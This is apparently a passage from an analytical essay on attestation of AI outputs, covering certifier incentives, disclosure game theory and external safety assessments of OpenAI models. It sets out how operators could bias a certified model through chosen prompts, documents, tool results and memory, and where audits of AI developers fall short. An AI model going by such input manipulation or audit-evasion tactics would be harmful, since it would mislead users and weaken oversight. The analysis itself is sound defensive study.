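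If χ is at least 3/4, the shop's best plan for 1,000 products is to recommend all of them, 375 good and 125 bad ones strongly and the other 125 good and 375 bad ones weakly. A strong recommendation raises the manager's belief that a product is good to 0.75, and she buys two. A weak one lowers it to 0.25, and she buys one, although she would be equally happy buying none.

If χ falls to 2/3, the shop writes its own reports on a third of the 500 bad products and strongly recommends all 167 of them. To keep the manager's belief at 0.75 after a strong recommendation, the certified policy must also strongly recommend all 500 good products. No good products are left to make a weak recommendation believable, so the policy advises against the remaining 333 bad ones. The shop's sales fall from 1,500 cleaners to 1,333. The manager benefits only from strong recommendations, and she now gets 667 instead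 of 500, each worth as much to her as before. The less reliable attestation therefore raises her total gain by a third. If χ falls any further, even an honest policy can't keep her belief at 0.75, and she loses that gain.

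## The incentives of chip makers, auditors and certifiers

The parties whose approval a buyer's browser relies on could mislead her without breaking into anything, just by signing something false or approving something they hadn't examined. At least five parties vouch for a report attested by a chip.

| Party | What it could falsify | What it could gain and lose | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
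| Chip maker | A certificate for a signing key that sits in a file, not in a chip | Gain: a cut of one shop's profits. Loss: the trust of everyone who uses its TEEs | Its own staff; outsiders would see a normal certificate |
| Cloud host | Where a machine is, or what is attached to its memory | Gain: a cut of one shop's profits. Loss: its large customers | Its own staff |
| Publisher of reference values | The list of approved measurements | Gain: every extra sale, if the shop is the publisher. Loss: its reputation, if it has one | Anyone who can rebuild the program from source |
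| Code auditor | A report on code it barely read | Gain: the fee and the next contract. Loss: its reputation | A second auditor, or the victims of an attack |
| Certifier of the model | A pass for a model that praises bad products | Gain: the fee and the next contract. Loss: its reputation | Another tester with access to the weights |

A mathematical proof makes the first two unnecessary, though the buyer still depends on the other three.

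A party that cares only about money will lie if

gain > (chance that someone notices) × (loss if they do)

If the shop makes $20 on each vacuum cleaner, 10,000 extra sales bring in $200,000, so it can't offer more than that for a false signature. Even with a 1% chance of exposure, a chip maker should refuse if exposure would cost it more than $20 million, which it almost certainly would. But a small certifier with a 10% chance of exposure should refuse only if it has more than $2 million to lose, and it may have less.

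Chip makers can favour their customers in ways less obvious than forgery. They decide which firmware counts as current, when to revoke a key and which attacks are out of scope. Lenient decisions save customers money and downtime.

### One company in several roles

Apple makes the chips for Private Cloud Compute, runs the servers and publishes the approved software. Giving all three roles to one company can be safer than dividing them among three. Suppose the buyer needs the chip maker, the host and the publisher all to be honest, and each is honest with probability 0.99. If they are separate companies that misbehave independently, all three are honest with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. If one company fills all three roles, and is honest either in all of them or in none, the probability is 99%. Separation helps when one party can catch another's misconduct, because a company is unlikely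 to expose its own.

Amazon likewise vouches for the isolation of its Nitro system. Microsoft and Google also ask for a good deal of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Microsoft signs a statement that an Azure machine is in its data centres. But the processor's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system, and outsiders can't match the running copy of that layer to the published source. Google signs the firmware it supplies but doesn't publish the firmware's source.

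The best argument for trusting these companies is commercial. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that it makes no business sense to order staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. This argument is persuasive for plots that need many people, but less so for an administrator acting alone, who needs no orders and has no accomplices to report the crime.

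Chip makers also have financial ties to the companies whose machines they vouch for. In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, both large users of its chips. It also agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, whose processors sign statements alongside Nvidia's GPUs in many attested services. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares if the two companies' chip deal met certain targets. These ties may give Nvidia and AMD a reason to delay disclosing bad news, such as a stolen key in a customer's data centre, though they give them little reason to forge a statement.

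### Signatures under legal compulsion

Governments have tried to compel technology companies to sign software or surrender their keys. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of its phone software so the FBI could get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. Three years earlier, a court had ordered the email provider Lavabit to surrender the private key that protected all its users' connections. Its owner, Ladar Levison, eventually handed over the key and shut the service down.

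*Physical integrity* is more concerned with national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records under a gag order. It issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, and that such a letter could force them to disclose signing keys. The law limits these letters to certain kinds of records, such as subscriber details, so a court order like the one Lavabit received seems a more likely way to obtain the keys.

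A government is unlikely to do this to sell vacuum cleaners, but an AI adviser that millions of people consult about an election is a more tempting target. Attestation protects such an adviser less than the number of companies involved might suggest, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American and one country's courts can reach them all. The US government also agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in Intel.

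### Why a paid certifier may reveal almost nothing

An honest certifier can still sell a certificate that carries no information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can test any product accurately. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and each seller, who knows its product's quality, decides whether to pay.

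For example, suppose that AI advisers are worth $0, $50 or $100 to a subscriber, with each type equally common. Subscribers can't tell the types apart, and competition makes them pay what they expect an adviser to be worth. They assume that an adviser without a certificate is worth $0.

If the certifier publishes exact grades, an adviser will pay at most what its grade is worth. The two better types of adviser will pay a fee of $50, but only the best will pay $100. The certifier earns an average of $33 per adviser at either fee.

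Now suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same seal. A sealed adviser is worth $50 on average, so subscribers pay $50 for it. Every seller will pay a fee of just under $50, because without the seal it would get nothing. The certifier therefore earns almost $50 per adviser. Subscribers break even but learn nothing from the seal. The sellers lose, because without a certifier they would each have charged $50 and kept it.

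If some products have negative value, so that trading them would be wasteful, Lizzeri's certifier rejects them and still reveals nothing about the rest. Many real pass-or-fail certificates are similar, in that nearly every applicant gets one.

The certifier's power depends on what buyers infer from a missing seal. Very few AI services carry any attestation today, so buyers have little reason to assume the worst of a service without one, and sellers have little reason to pay for a seal that tells buyers nothing. The risk that sellers will pay for such a seal grows as certificates become normal. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

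### Shopping for a certificate

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models how competition between rating agencies can also harm investors. In the model, a company that wants to sell a bond asks an agency for a rating, sees it, and pays only if it decides to publish it. An agency therefore earns nothing from a bad rating, and it inflates the rating if the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. With two agencies, the company can pick the more favourable rating, and investors who take ratings at face value may be worse off than under a monopoly. Rating inflation is worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agency.

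Shopping does harm even if every certifier is honest. Suppose that 30% of pipelines deserve a certificate, and that a certifier passes all of those and, by mistake, 10% of the others. A shop with an undeserving pipeline tries one certifier after another and shows only the first pass. After n attempts,

chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Certifiers the shop can try | Undeserving pipelines that get a certificate | Chance that a certified pipeline deserves it |
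|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 51% |
| 6 | 47% | 48% |

The calculation assumes that the certifiers' mistakes are independent. If they all run the same tests, they will make the same mistakes, and the shop gains little by trying more certifiers. A public register could also help if certifiers had to list each engagement before testing began, because the buyer's software could then detect the five failures that came before a pass.

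The evidence from credit ratings mostly supports the pessimistic view. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 bundles of debt and found that a leading agency often adjusted its own model's results in the issuer's favour. The bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the rise of Fitch, the third large agency. As Fitch gained market share, its two older rivals gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well.

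The insurance ratings market developed differently. A.M. Best had long dominated it when Standard & Poor's entered. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's set stricter standards for a comparable grade, and that the better insurers within each A.M. Best grade sought a second rating to stand out. A strict certifier can therefore find customers if buyers notice which certifiers are strict.

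### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most direct evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and under the usual system each plant picks and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the state's regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

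The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'.

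Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

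Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the usual system's problem was not simply that it attracted dishonest auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the pay or the repeat visits.

Repeat visits should work even better for AI models. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor caught with a wrong reading can blame the weather or the coal. But a model's weights stay the same, and a second team can use their hash to confirm that it is testing exactly what the first team tested.

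They may not need to repeat many audits. Suppose a certifier can earn $20,000 by passing a bad model, a repeat audit exposes such a pass 80% of the time, and an exposed certifier loses $500,000 in future business. Cheating stops paying when the share of audits repeated is above

20,000 / (0.8 × 500,000) = 5%

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can audit a leading AI model, and an auditor drawn at random still needs the developer to give it access. The central pool that pays auditors also needs a source of money. A levy on all developers would provide it without letting any one of them reward a lenient auditor, though they would share an interest in keeping all auditors lenient.

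### What happened at DigiNotar

The web already depends on a system of certifiers much like the one attestation needs. Companies called certificate authorities vouch that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers accept their signatures. DigiNotar was a Dutch authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including a single certificate that covered every Google site. Someone then used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

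DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. The false Google certificate became known in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which carried its own list of acceptable keys for Google sites. The browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

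DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows that a certifier can lose its whole business, but that risk didn't make the company honest. It may have encouraged DigiNotar to hide the intrusion, because disclosure was likely to ruin the company, while silence gave it some chance of survival.

Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to several transparency logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without these receipts. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, since the logs themselves don't detect false ones.

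In 2015, Google found an unrequested certificate for its own site in the logs. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec first admitted to 23 improper test certificates, and the count later rose above 2,500. Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

Logging certificates works on the web because each one names a site, whose owner has a reason to complain if it is false. A chip maker's certificate names a chip, so no victim would recognise a false one in a log. Someone would also have to compare the log with the number of chips the company had made or sold. More people can check a log of reference values, since anyone who can rebuild the program can verify an entry.

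### Requiring two signatures

DigiNotar could impersonate Google, which had never been its customer, because browsers accept any authority's signature for any website. Each extra authority therefore adds risk. If there are 100 of them and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A browser that demanded signatures from two independent roots would be safer, because an attacker would have to forge both:

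chance of forging both = (chance of forging A) × (chance of forging B, given that A is forged)

Suppose each of two roots, A and B, has a 5% chance of being forgeable. If they fail independently, the chance that both are forgeable is 0.25%. If B is forgeable in half the cases where A is, the chance is 2.5%. If anything that breaks A also breaks B, the chance is still 5%, so the second signature adds no protection against forgery.

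TEE.fail defeated both Intel's and Nvidia's protections, so a shop that can use it on its own server may well be able to forge statements from both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, although they are nominally two separate roots of trust. A better pair of roots would have different weaknesses. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a host signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A thief who extracts a key from a processor at home can't produce the host's signature. *Physical integrity* calls the format Intel's most important near-term development, but adds that the tools to use it had not yet shipped. A chip's statement and a zero-knowledge proof would also make a good pair, since an attack on memory chips doesn't help anyone break a hash function.

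A buyer could also have several unrelated hosts run the same program and compare their answers. One honest host is then enough to expose a false answer, provided that the software makes honest answers identical. However, each additional host is another place from which her question could leak. Requiring the extra signature also reduces reliability. If each root's service is unavailable 1% of the time, requiring both makes the adviser unavailable almost 2% of the time.

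The shop gains nothing from better attestation once buyers trust it enough to buy, so demand for a second root of trust would have to come from regulators or browser makers. No combination of chips protects against a careless certifier, because Intel, Nvidia and the host can all sign truthfully for a model that should never have passed certification.

### Making certifiers liable

If certifiers had to compensate buyers for false certificates, they would have more to lose, but they couldn't lose more than their assets. A firm with $1 million in assets and a 10% chance of being caught has an expected loss of at most $100,000, however much buyers can legally claim. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer with more at stake would want to examine the certifier's methods.

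In July 2010, the US Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in a bond's official documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. The rules required ratings in the documents for bonds backed by loans, so new sales of these bonds stalled. Within days, the regulator allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the law. After it passed, ratings were lower, false warnings of default were more common, and downgrades were less informative. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming more pessimistic rather than more accurate. A certifier of AI models could do the same by failing every model it had any doubt about. The repeat audits in Gujarat avoid this problem if the penalty applies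 to errors in both directions.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

A certifier of a secret model can examine only what the developer shows it. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from the inside. They will study training, safeguards and monitoring. They will not certify any product, but a certifier would need similar access and face similar pressures.

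Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves each person and decides on requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

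| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw | OpenAI, by agreement with Transluce |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | OpenAI pays for computing only |
| Who checks the auditor | Rarely anyone | Engineers, at a random sample of plants | Nobody, under the published terms |

The lack of a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which only OpenAI can grant. An auditor whose work and standing depend on access has some reason not to offend the company that provides it, much as the auditors in Gujarat had reason not to offend the plants.

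Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer arrangement, with a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

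Mowshowitz also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a larger conflict of interest than an audit fee would create.

The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Ten days after his pledge, the company set out what it wanted assessors to test and how, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to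 talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards exist yet. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

The right to describe the restrictions may be the most useful of the terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report, and METR disclosed this at the top of the report. Apollo has already used its own right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think this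 could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

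## Attested reports as evidence a sender may show or withhold

If the chips, proofs and certifiers all work as they should, an attested report is what economists call hard evidence, which a sender can hide but can't fake. For example, if the certified adviser warns against a vacuum cleaner, the shop can leave the signed warning on its server and put an unsigned recommendation on the page.

A valid attestation proves only that this pipeline produced this output from this input. How much the buyer can learn from it about the cleaner depends on how often the pipeline is right. If 30% of products are good, and the pipeline recommends 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, a recommended cleaner has a 79% chance of being good. If it instead recommends 70% of the bad ones, the chance is 36% and she shouldn't buy, although the attestation is just as valid.

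The shop may also choose what the model reads, or run the pipeline several times and show the best result. We set both aside for now and assume the pipeline is accurate, meaning that it recommends every good product and no bad one. An attested recommendation then proves that the cleaner is good. It is harder to say what the buyer should conclude when she doesn't get one. An unsigned recommendation is no better than silence, because the shop could write one about any product.

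### Why silence can give a seller away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers can sometimes learn everything sellers know, even when sellers are free to withhold it. For example, suppose the attested adviser gives each cleaner a score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, all equally common. A cleaner is worth its score in dollars, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth.

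1. If every shop hides its score, buyers pay the average, $50.
2. Shops with a score of 60 or 80 can get more than $50 by showing it, so they do.
3. Buyers realise that a hidden score must be 20 or 40, and pay $30. Shops with a score of 40 now gain by showing it too.
4. Only the shops with a score of 20 are still silent. Buyers work this out and pay $20.

Economists call this unravelling. It requires that showing a score costs nothing, that buyers know every shop has one, and that they draw the right conclusion when a shop doesn't show its score. A shop must also earn more whenever buyers think even slightly better of its product.

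The last condition fails if the buyer can only buy or not buy, as Titova and Zhang point out. Suppose 60% of products are good, not 30%. The buyer needs at least a 50% chance that the product is good, so she now buys without any evidence. If every shop stays silent, every shop makes the sale and none can gain by showing an attestation, so shops with bad products can hide among the rest. When only 30% of products are good, a silent shop sells nothing, so shops with good products have to attest, and those with bad products stand out.

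Unravelling can still happen in the 60% case if shops with good products attest even though they gain nothing by it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, call this truth-leaning, and argue that it is natural because people need a reason not to tell the whole truth. An AI service could attest simply because a default setting attaches an attestation to every answer. If all the shops are silent, a buyer who considers 1,000 products buys all of them, including 400 bad ones, whereas she buys only the 600 good ones if shops with good products attest by default.

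### When some sellers have nothing to show

When attestation is rare, an unattested answer usually means the service can't attest. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied a similar problem in company accounts, where investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

Go back to the four scores, and suppose that half of all shops have no means of attesting. Shops with an attested 60 or 80 show it. Silence now comes from the shops that can't attest, whose cleaners are worth $50 on average, and from the shops that are hiding a 20 or a 40. Buyers pay

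(1/2 × 50 + 1/8 × 20 + 1/8 × 40) / (3/4) ≈ $43

A shop with a score of 40 does better by hiding it, so unravelling stops halfway. The shops that can't attest lose about $7 per cleaner on average, and the shops that choose to hide their scores gain that money.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer who only decides whether to buy. Let 60% of products be good, and let a be the share of shops that can attest, which is the same for good and bad products. Shops with a good product attest if they can. Silence then comes from the good products whose shops can't attest, a share 0.6(1 − a) of all products, and from all the bad products, a share of 0.4. So

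chance that a silent shop's product is good = 0.6(1 − a) / (1 − 0.6a)

This falls to 0.5 when a is 1/3.

| Share of shops that can attest | Chance that a silent shop's product is good | Sold per 1,000 | Of which bad | Good bought minus bad bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 47% | 240 | 0 | 240 |
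| 0.8 | 23% | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 1 | 0% | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Until a third of shops can attest, a missing attestation shouldn't change the buyer's decision. Beyond that point, she should refuse every shop that doesn't attest, including honest ones. At a = 0.4, 360 of every 1,000 products are good but can't be sold, because their shops can't attest and buyers can't distinguish them from the 400 bad ones.

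The threshold depends on how much buyers trust the shop to begin with. If a share p of its products are good, the buyer tolerates silence as long as

a ≤ 2 − 1/p

For a retailer with p = 0.9, the threshold is 89%, so a well-regarded company could go without attestation long after most of its competitors had adopted it. If p is below 0.5, the buyer never buys from a silent shop. A less accurate pipeline also makes her more willing to buy from a silent shop, because some good products fail its test. If the pipeline recommends 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, the threshold in the 60% example rises from 33% to 40%.

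The right value of a is the chance that this shop could have attested this answer. If the buyer sees attestations on all the shop's other product pages, she might put a at 0.95, and the chance that the product without one is good drops to 7%. The shop may blame a server fault for the missing attestation, and sometimes that will be true. But every shop with a bad product could offer the same excuse, so she should give it weight only if she knows how often such faults occur.

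Below the threshold, attestation costs a shop money without bringing it extra sales, so shops may never adopt it if buyers are already inclined to buy. When buyers are suspicious, a shop with a good product can't sell anything without evidence and would give up much of its profit to get it. Voluntary attestation therefore seems more likely to begin with unknown sellers than with famous ones.

### Whether evidence can replace a promise

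If 30% of products are good, a shop that can bind itself to a reporting rule sells 60% of its products, and a shop that can only prove the truth sells 30%. Evidence can sometimes close this gap. Titova and Zhang prove that a sender who has evidence but no commitment can do as well as a committed one if some best rule meets two conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same decision by the receiver.
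- In every state, the sender gets at least as much as it would by proving the state outright.

If the receiver has only two choices, the requirement about proving the state is never an obstacle, so randomness is the only possible one. The 3/7 rule fails because it is random and so treats identical bad products differently.

Bad products seldom all have the same fault. Suppose that there are seven possible faults, each equally bad for the buyer and each affecting a different 10% of products, so 30% are good. A certified pipeline prints "pass" if a product is good or has one of faults 1 to 3. Then 60% of products pass, and half of those are good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy. A shop whose product has fault 5 can't get a pass. A shop with a good product already makes the sale, so it has no reason to prove anything more. The shop therefore sells 60% of its products without promising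 anything.

Titova and Zhang show that if quality varies continuously and the receiver has two choices, the sender can always do as well in this way as it could with commitment. With a finite number of states, the sender's payoff falls short by less than the probability of one state. For example, if no state has a probability above 1%, the shop's sales come within one percentage point of the best it could do with commitment.

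This helps the shop but not the buyer, who gets as many bad cleaners as good ones. It also depends on shops with good products showing only a bare pass. If they instead prove that their cleaners have no fault, a bare pass will mean fault 1, 2 or 3, and sales will fall back to 30%. Buyers should therefore prefer certified pipelines that report details, such as the fault itself, over those that report only a pass.

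Even the 3/7 rule can work without a promise if a machine does the randomising. In Titova and Zhang's version, each product comes with a random number that the sender can't choose, and the sender may hide the number but not lie about it. An AI pipeline would work the same way if it drew its random seed only once for each product. It would recommend 3/7 of the bad products, and a shop selling one of the other bad products would have no recommendation to show. A shop that could draw again would keep drawing until it got a recommendation. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), Bayesian persuasion can survive some selection of this kind if the receiver allows for it.

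The buyer may want to make a commitment too. Her browser's maker could announce in advance how the browser will treat unattested answers, hoping to persuade shops to show bad results. Hart and colleagues find that, under fairly general conditions, the receiver can do just as well without such an announcement, by judging each case as it comes.

In one example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay policy in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them from professors with no evidence and pays both groups their combined average of 50.

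To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to promise a higher salary for revealing it than for staying silent. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so the promise would move both groups' salaries further from what they are worth. The dean's best policy is to pay 90 for good evidence and 50 to everyone else, the same salaries that result when no policy is announced.

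The result needs four conditions. Senders must want the highest reward they can get, whatever their evidence. For any belief about the sender, the receiver must have one ideal reward and do worse the further the actual reward is from it. Senders must be able to show all their evidence or pass for someone who has less, and they must lean towards the truth.

Commitment can help if the senders want different things. Suppose half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50 because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean can promise 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, the professors with bad evidence are willing to reveal it, since 30 and 70 are equally far from 50. The dean must then keep the promise and pay the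 others 10 more than they are worth. Almost all shops want more sales, so this exception matters little to someone buying a vacuum cleaner.

The buyer makes a yes-or-no decision rather than choosing a salary, but the table above gives the same answer for her. Refusing all unattested products gets her 600a more good products than bad ones, and accepting them gets her 200 more. She would choose whichever is larger, with or without announcing it first. Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to count silence against a defendant. By the same logic, requiring buyers to ignore missing attestations would only deprive them of information.

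### How people treat silence in the laboratory

All of this assumes that senders and receivers reason well. Fréchette and colleagues, whose experiment with coloured balls showed senders abandoning their announced rules, also tested what happens when senders can't lie. The sender still wanted the receiver to guess red, and one ball in three was red. In the verifiable version, the sender could only name the true colour or send a message that named no colour. The announced rule governed the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time. Each of the 384 students played 25 rounds of one of the six versions, and the results come from the last ten rounds.

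The table shows how informative the senders' messages were, on a scale from 0 (no use to a perfect reasoner) to 1 (always revealed the colour).

| How often the announced rule applied | Sender can't lie: predicted, observed | Sender can lie: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57, 0.84 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50, 0.77 | 0.50, 0.34 |

Theory predicts that commitment makes senders who can't lie less informative, because it lets them make silence a favorable sign. A fully committed sender who wants the receiver to guess red should stay silent about all the red balls and half of the blue ones. Silence then means a 50% chance of red, which is just enough to make the receiver guess red. Senders moved in this direction, but much less than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to "commitment blindness", in which some senders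 choose the rule they would follow if they weren't bound by it.

Fully committed senders were over twice as informative when they couldn't lie as when they could, although theory predicts no difference. The gap was wider in receivers' actual guesses, whose correlation with the ball's colour was 0.68 when senders couldn't lie and 0.22 when they could. If people behave similarly outside the laboratory, evidence that can't be faked may help readers more than a binding promise does.

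Receivers also gave the announced rule more weight in interpreting silence when it bound the sender more firmly. When the rule made red more likely than not after a silent message, they guessed red more often than when it didn't, by 56 percentage points if the rule always applied but only 14 if it applied 20% of the time. A reader who gets an unattested answer should likewise take silence as a good sign only if something holds the sender to a rule that makes it one. But silence is harder to interpret for AI answers, because readers often don't know whether the operator could have attested, whereas receivers in this experiment knew that every sender could prove the colour.

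Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, without having made any commitment. Both players stated their beliefs about what the other was doing. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more.

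Shoppers get little feedback of the kind that helped these receivers. The buyer may find out that her cleaner is bad, but she is unlikely to find out that the shop had an attested warning and hid it. A shop with thousands of customers can easily measure how many buy without an attestation. Fréchette and colleagues cite studies that found unravelling was also incomplete outside the laboratory, for nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants.

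Trusting silent shops too much does little harm while attestation is rare, but more as it spreads. Suppose a buyer ignores missing attestations (or never notices them) in a market where 60% of products are good. If 20% of shops can attest, she loses nothing, because buying from silent shops is the right decision anyway. If 80% can, she buys 520 products from silent shops for every 1,000 she considers, and 400 of those 520 are bad.

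## Prompts, documents and other inputs the attestation leaves out

A shop that can't fake an attestation can still choose the certified model's inputs. Suppose the model answers faithfully, using only the documents it receives. If the shop gives it three glowing reviews of a bad vacuum cleaner and leaves out seven complaints, the model will recommend the vacuum cleaner, and every signature and proof on the answer will be valid.

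### Which inputs the evidence covers

The hardware measures some inputs at startup, and a certifier can approve their reference values. The serving program hashes other inputs as they arrive and signs the hashes. A signed hash prevents the shop from later claiming that the input was different, but it doesn't mean that anyone has approved the input. The shop is free to change any input that the evidence doesn't cover.

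| Input | Usual treatment | What the shop could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Measured | Little, if someone has read the code |
| Weights | Often free; hashed in the best designs | Substitute a cheaper model |
| System prompt | Hashed with the rest of the input, or free | Tell the model to favour some products |
| Retrieved documents | Hashed with the rest of the input, or free | Leave out bad reviews |
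| Tool results | Hashed with the rest of the input, or free | Supply an invented test score |
| Memory (notes from earlier conversations) | Hashed with the rest of the input, or free | Add a note that the buyer dislikes a rival brand |
| Output filter | Code measured if it runs in the TEE; its rules may load later as data | Block answers that contain warnings |

Documents, tool results and memory change from one question to the next, so nobody can publish a reference value for them in advance. A design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts the main inputs under one signature:

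signature = Sign(Hash(system prompt, committed inputs, model, output))

Changing any of the four makes the check fail. But a buyer who doesn't have the prompt can't recompute the hash. If the shop publishes a separate hash of its prompt, she can tell whether the prompt is the same as yesterday's, but not what it contains.

### Ten documents and an honest model

Suppose the shop has ten documents about a cleaner. Each is favourable with probability 0.7 if the cleaner is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently of the others. As before, 30% of products are good. The certified model reads three documents and truthfully reports that all three are favourable.

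If the three are a random draw, the buyer multiplies her initial odds by 0.7/0.3 for each document:

odds = (0.3/0.7) × (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 5.44

probability of "good" = 5.44/6.44 ≈ 0.84

If the shop picked them, she learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. To find how likely that is, subtract the chance of none, one or two:

if good: 1 − (0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸) ≈ 0.998

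if bad: 1 − (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸) ≈ 0.617

probability of "good" = 0.3 × 0.998 / (0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.617) ≈ 0.41

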